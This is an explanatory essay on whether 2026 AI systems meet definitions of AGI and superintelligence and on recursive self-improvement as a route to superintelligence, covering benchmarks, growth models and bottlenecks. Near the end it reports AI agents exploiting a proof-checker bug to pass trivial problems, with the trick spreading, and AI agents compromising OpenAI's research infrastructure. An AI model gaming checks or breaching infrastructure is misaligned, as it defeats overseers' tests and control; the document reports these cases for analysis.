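AI systems are still below professional level at much ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time reached that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

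A score of 100% on this index would be far above human level. If two equally good professionals did the same projects, a judge would rate the first one's work at least as good as the second's about half the time, or somewhat more often if there were many ties. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is therefore closer to the freelancers' level than it may appear. If Fable 5.2 fails mainly at certain kinds of project, an employer could still give it the others.

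Leading models also differ in whether they admit to not knowing something. On a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly and declined to answer the rest. Few firms would keep an accountant who gave wrong answers that often instead of admitting ignorance. However, Artificial Analysis does not report how often people guess on the same questions, so the figure alone does not put the model below human level.

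### One system or several

The best results of 2026 came from different systems, and nobody has built one that achieves them all. Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% of the questions it could not answer. The Riemann proof came from Claude, but Claude is a family of models, and one model's result does not show that all the others could repeat it.

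AGI Society makes the same point about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI announced a proof within days of declaring the AGI era, but an internal model more capable than Astra produced it. Astra translated the proof into formal language and verified it. The result is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence of the abilities of Astra, the model Huang and Brockman were praising.

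Marcus and Brundage's bet allows developers to adapt a system to each task at modest cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A company could get around this by writing a program that passes each request to whichever model handles it best. If only performance matters, the combination would count as a single system. But the program would have to recognise which model suited each request and, on a long project, carry over everything one model had learned to the next. The combination might well score lower than the best individual model on each test.

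### Verdicts on five definitions

The table therefore judges single systems, and only those with published results. AI companies have stronger models that they have not released.

| Definition | Met in 2026? | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | Yes | Astra alone handles research mathematics, unfamiliar games, programming and office software | An agreed number for "many" |
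| Most economically valuable work | No | The best system matches professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects, and these exclude physical work | A sample of all paid work, weighted by pay |
| What people typically can do | Not shown | Astra beats the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, but Marcus knew of no AI that had passed even the four everyday tasks | A determined search for failures, and human scores for memory, learning and social skills |
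| All human cognitive abilities | No | Fable 5.2 falls short of professionals on 58.7% of freelance projects | Good tests of invention and of learning over months |
| ASI | No | AI is far beyond people in some fields and behind them in others | Comparisons with large groups of experts |

The easiest claim to defend is that the AI systems of 2026 meet the "many tasks" definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. No engineer built a separate program for each of these tasks. If that much variety is enough for AGI, then AGI probably arrived before Astra, as the *Nature* comment argued in February.

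The third verdict is the most likely to change. Nobody has published the search for failures that Shane Legg proposed, and in November Legg still treated minimal AGI, his name for this standard, as yet to come. Marcus's remark that no AI had passed any of the ten tasks is weak evidence against AI systems meeting the standard, because he was reporting what he knew of on the day Astra came out, and some of the tasks may not have been tried.

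For "most economically valuable work", the trend matters more than the current score. If Fable 5.2's successors keep improving at close to the recent rate, they will soon pass half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. That would still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans, because the index excludes physical jobs and measures only whether work is as good as a person's.

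On the same evidence, current systems therefore meet one definition of AGI but not others, and another benchmark record will change that only if it covers something the stricter definitions require and current systems lack. ASI is a simpler case, because one large field in which people still do better is enough to rule it out. *From AGI to ASI* requires superiority in virtually all domains. The Riemann proof may already meet the report's standard within number theory, where generations of specialists had failed to solve the problem for 167 years, but in the month of the proof, even the AI system with the best published score on ordinary freelance projects did worse than professionals on more than half of them.

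## Recursive self-improvement as a route from AGI to superintelligence

Writers on superintelligence describe recursive self-improvement in three ways. Most often, they describe it as a route from AGI to ASI, in which somebody builds an AGI that designs better and better successors until one of them is an ASI. The process could also lead to ASI without AGI coming first, if it starts with a system that is excellent at AI research but too narrow to count as AGI. More recently, companies have begun to pursue recursive self-improvement as a milestone in its own right. Willison (2026) commented, "I think it's their new AGI," after OpenAI published two pieces about it on one day in September 2026.

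Recursive self-improvement could lead from AGI to superintelligence or reach superintelligence without AGI, depending on how many abilities a system needs before it can start improving itself. The oldest argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that it needs all of them.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage in which I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. It can be set out in four steps:

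1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Ord points out that Good only implied the repetition in the last step of his argument. That step is also the weakest, because after a machine designs a better successor, the next improvement may be much harder.

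Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but the argument relies only on its ability to design machines. It could be hopeless at poetry and law and still design better machines. Breadth matters for the argument's conclusion, because later machines would leave human intelligence behind in poetry and law only if they were good at those too.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a stricter version in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as exceeding the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

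Chalmers defends the move from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily adjust the process to produce something far more intelligent, whereas engineers can adjust a computer program. To get from AI+ to AI++, he must also assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% more intelligent designer could make only a 1% more intelligent successor, the gains would soon shrink to almost nothing.

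Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without a general notion of intelligence. It then needs one ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are better at making systems with still more of it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. The argument also needs gains in that ability to produce gains in other abilities. This is a separate claim, and the breadth of the resulting system's abilities depends on it.

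### Seed AI

A "seed AI" is a system that starts recursive self-improvement without already being superintelligent. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 described an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself. A seed AI needs enough skill to make the next improvement, but it doesn't have to be able to write a novel or comfort a friend.

Current systems do not closely match the original picture of an AI that rewrites itself. They mostly help engineers write code, run experiments and prepare training data for a later model. Ord counts all of this as recursive self-improvement, even when people still do nearly all the work. The self-improving system today is therefore a company's researchers together with their AI systems, and the question is how much of the work the researchers can hand over to the AI.

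In the earlier example of ten tasks, recursive self-improvement could start at year 0 if AI research depended only on the system's strongest abilities. That is five years before the system would be AGI under an "all tasks" rule. If AI research also depended on the weakest ability, self-improvement could not start until that ability caught up, and by then the system would already be AGI. *A Definition of AGI* defines Recursive AI separately from AGI, which leaves open the possibility that self-improvement starts first.

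Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI research may be one of the first jobs that machines can do, whereas the machine-learning researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected it to be one of the last. The work is mainly digital, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies know it better than any other job and have a strong commercial reason to automate it. Those companies have quickly handed over programming to AI, which supports the argument, although programming is only part of research.

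### A model of the feedback

Even if AI took over all AI research, progress would not necessarily accelerate. Economists' models of innovation make the reason clear. Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A follows a simple rule:

growth rate of A = c × A<sup>a − b</sup>

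Here c is a constant. The exponent a, the return to effort, measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If a is less than 1, some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.8. When A doubles, the extra researchers double its growth rate, but the harder ideas multiply that rate by 0.57. Together these raise the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If b were 1.2, the growth rate would fall with each doubling, and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

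| a − b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. Even in the bottom row the improvement continues, but each doubling takes longer, so nothing explodes.

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that even infinitely many of them would take only about 7.7 years in total. Taken literally, the model implies that A becomes infinite at that point. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The model could still describe the first several doublings well and fail only later, when a limit it leaves out becomes important.

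### Estimates of the return to AI research

The sign of a − b determines whether progress accelerates, so researchers usually estimate the ratio a/b, which they call r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. When progress is steady, r is also the number of times the software doubles in quality each time research effort doubles.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the returns to AI R&D could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate after full automation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden also accounted for the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and for how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about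 a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so they are not independent.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2). Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

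The central estimates average 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 17 months.

An a of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that a is at most 1 in the standard economic model, because researchers get in each other's way. If a is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The uncertainty about r affects the forecast more, since an r below 1 would remove the acceleration altogether.

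The estimates of r itself have several problems. They come from years when companies were also buying many more chips, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. They are also based on the number of people who publish papers, which is only a proxy for research effort. On the other hand, most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which have recently been large. Chan and colleagues say that better estimates would need figures only the companies have, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

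### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the singularity hypothesis assumes implausibly fast growth over a long period, and that its defenders have not produced the strong evidence such a claim needs. His reasons include ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks, physical limits and the possibility that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it.

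Ideas do get harder to find. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But this does not settle whether r is below 1. The same report puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 a year, or about 23 doublings in forty years. An 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings, so the ratio gives a rough r of more than 5 for chips. Chip research also required a lot of spending on equipment, so the return to the researchers alone was lower.

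Thorstad's point about slow growth in intelligence is harder to assess. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in abilities such as playing chess. Ord replies to such claims that the result depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly if measured by rating but exponentially if measured by odds, and nobody has shown that either is the true measure of skill. Ord's reply removes this evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

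Thorstad's strongest objection concerns bottlenecks, which the growth model leaves out. At least two of them, computing power and time, directly affect AI research.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

An AI company that automated research could run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day. This estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones.

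Those researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Suppose a company uses half its chips to train its largest model and the other half to run tests, each using 1% as much computing as the training run. It can run 100 tests in the time it takes to train the model. If better software makes all computing ten times as efficient, the company can train a model that is effectively ten times larger, but each test of ideas for that model also has to be effectively ten times larger. The company can still run only 100 tests, which 20 million researchers would have to share.

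Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. Some improvements need no experiments, such as replacing a calculation with a mathematically equivalent one that takes fewer steps.

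The time each round of the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the "generation time", is a separate limit. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

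If no doubling can take less than three months, however, the computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. From then on they double every three months, a fast but constant rate. Ord proves more generally that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero. Training a leading model can now take three months or more. Companies can shorten some loops by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but probably not without limit.

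He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would speed up while AI replaced people, hold at a fast, steady rate once the loop could not get any shorter, and then level off. The plateau might or might not be far above human ability, because the limit could come from the algorithms, the chips or the training data.

### Efficiency is not breadth

The growth model also has no separate variable for breadth, which is folded into A. Many models treat A as efficiency, so an improvement means more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His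 own model separates efficiency gains, which supply more AI labour, from capability gains, which let AI do research tasks it couldn't do before.

Capability gains can be narrow too. Recent systems have learned mathematics and programming largely by trying many solutions and automatically checking which ones work. AI research suits this method because an agent can change training code and measure the effect. In biology, feedback can take weeks and be expensive, and for a novel or a legal strategy there may be no agreed measure of success. Ord concludes that even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that exceeds people in every area.

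A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake every ten hours on an office task, then one every thousand hours, and then none. The average time between its mistakes has become infinite, but it has only reached 100% reliability on that task. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it could still be poor at learning on the job or inventing things.

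A system short of AGI could start an intelligence explosion and end up with even more uneven abilities, far better than any person at programming but still worse than the median person at tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. The process would lead to ASI only if the improved systems also found ways to learn those tasks. They might, because how to train a model without quick feedback is itself a problem in AI research.

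### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much research they delegate to AI. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

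Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's agents were then doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

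Anthropic's figures have risen even faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The two companies define their measures differently, so comparing 26% with 46% does not show which is further ahead.

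These percentages are a weaker guide to speed than they seem, because the steps left to people set the pace, as in the earlier example of a ten-step job. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast, compared with a hundred times at 99%. Almost all of the possible acceleration comes from the last few tasks. To take over from people entirely, a seed AI needs every ability that AI research uses, though not every human ability, so the "all tasks" standard still applies within AI research.

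One of those abilities may be deciding which research is worth doing. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Models may still be better at judging ideas that an experiment can quickly test than at judging which problems matter.

If judgement is the missing ability, people will keep making the judgements while AI does more and more of the other work, and progress will speed up without exploding. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. They add that, if METR's recent trend continues, AI should be able to do tasks that take people several months by mid-2028, though METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research.

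### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes to superintelligence, one of which is recursive improvement. The table lists the frictions that most directly affect each route.

| Route | How it leads from AGI to ASI | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more chips and more data | Shortage of good training data; cost of chips and energy |
| New paradigms | A different design or way of training | Research gets harder; nobody can predict breakthroughs |
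| Collectives of agents | Many AGI systems working as an organisation or a market | Poor coordination; identical copies may add little; errors spread |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves AI | Slow experiments; lack of reliable tests above human level |

Scaling has the longest track record. The report estimates that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing for the money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by about ten a year. Good human-written text may run out before 2030, but AI can generate some of its own training data, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

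Scaling might not be enough if current systems can only recombine human ideas. The report calls this possibility the "abstraction barrier" and illustrates it with a model trained only on what people knew before Newton. According to the report, such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Overcoming the barrier might require a new paradigm that lets AI form concepts from its own observations, and testing those concepts against the physical world would take time.

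Groups of AI systems could overcome a limit on individual ability. A human chief executive cannot talk to 100,000 employees, so companies need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive could communicate with all of them at once. Human organisations also benefit from members who know different things, and it is much less certain that 100,000 copies of one model would bring enough different ideas to a problem.

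The report describes the lack of good tests as one of the most plausible barriers to recursive improvement. Systems that improve themselves need a reliable way to tell whether a change makes them better. In one experiment, a group of AI agents tried to prove hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents protested, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A self-improvement loop with a faulty test could keep producing systems that are better only at exploiting the fault.

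People could also slow any of the four routes on purpose, though competition between companies and countries discourages this. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, stopped for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A two-week pause makes little difference to a process that takes years, but it would matter much more if a year's progress took five weeks.

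The routes can reinforce one another. AI that improves algorithms makes scaling cheaper and might find the next paradigm. The report describes three kinds of recursive improvement. In the first, AI improves code and designs. In the second, it produces proofs, tools and data that make later systems more capable. In the third, AI systems divide work among specialists and use the savings to support more of them. The last two resemble how people became more capable over the past few thousand years while their brains changed little.

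### Definition or forecast

Recursive self-improvement should not be part of the definition of ASI, since ASI could also arrive by scaling or through a collective. If two identical systems outperformed large groups of experts at virtually everything, both should count as superintelligent, even if one came from recursive self-improvement and human engineers built the other.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a superintelligence to show self-improvement that keeps accelerating. A system would then stop counting as a superintelligence if a government forbade it to work on AI, even if it remained as good as ever at medicine, law and war. Every superintelligence would also lose its status when it reached the limits of what software can do, even though it would be at its most capable then.

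AI research is a cognitive task, so a system that far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks will almost certainly exceed them at AI research. Definitions of ASI therefore already include the ability to improve AI, but they don't require anyone to use it.

Self-improvement belongs in forecasts because it greatly affects them. In the growth model, changing a − b from −0.2 to 0.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from 20 years to less than six, and current estimates cannot rule out either value. Forecasters would learn more from companies' figures on how long each round of improvement takes than from announcements that AGI has arrived. Ord wants governments to consider requiring companies to provide these figures.
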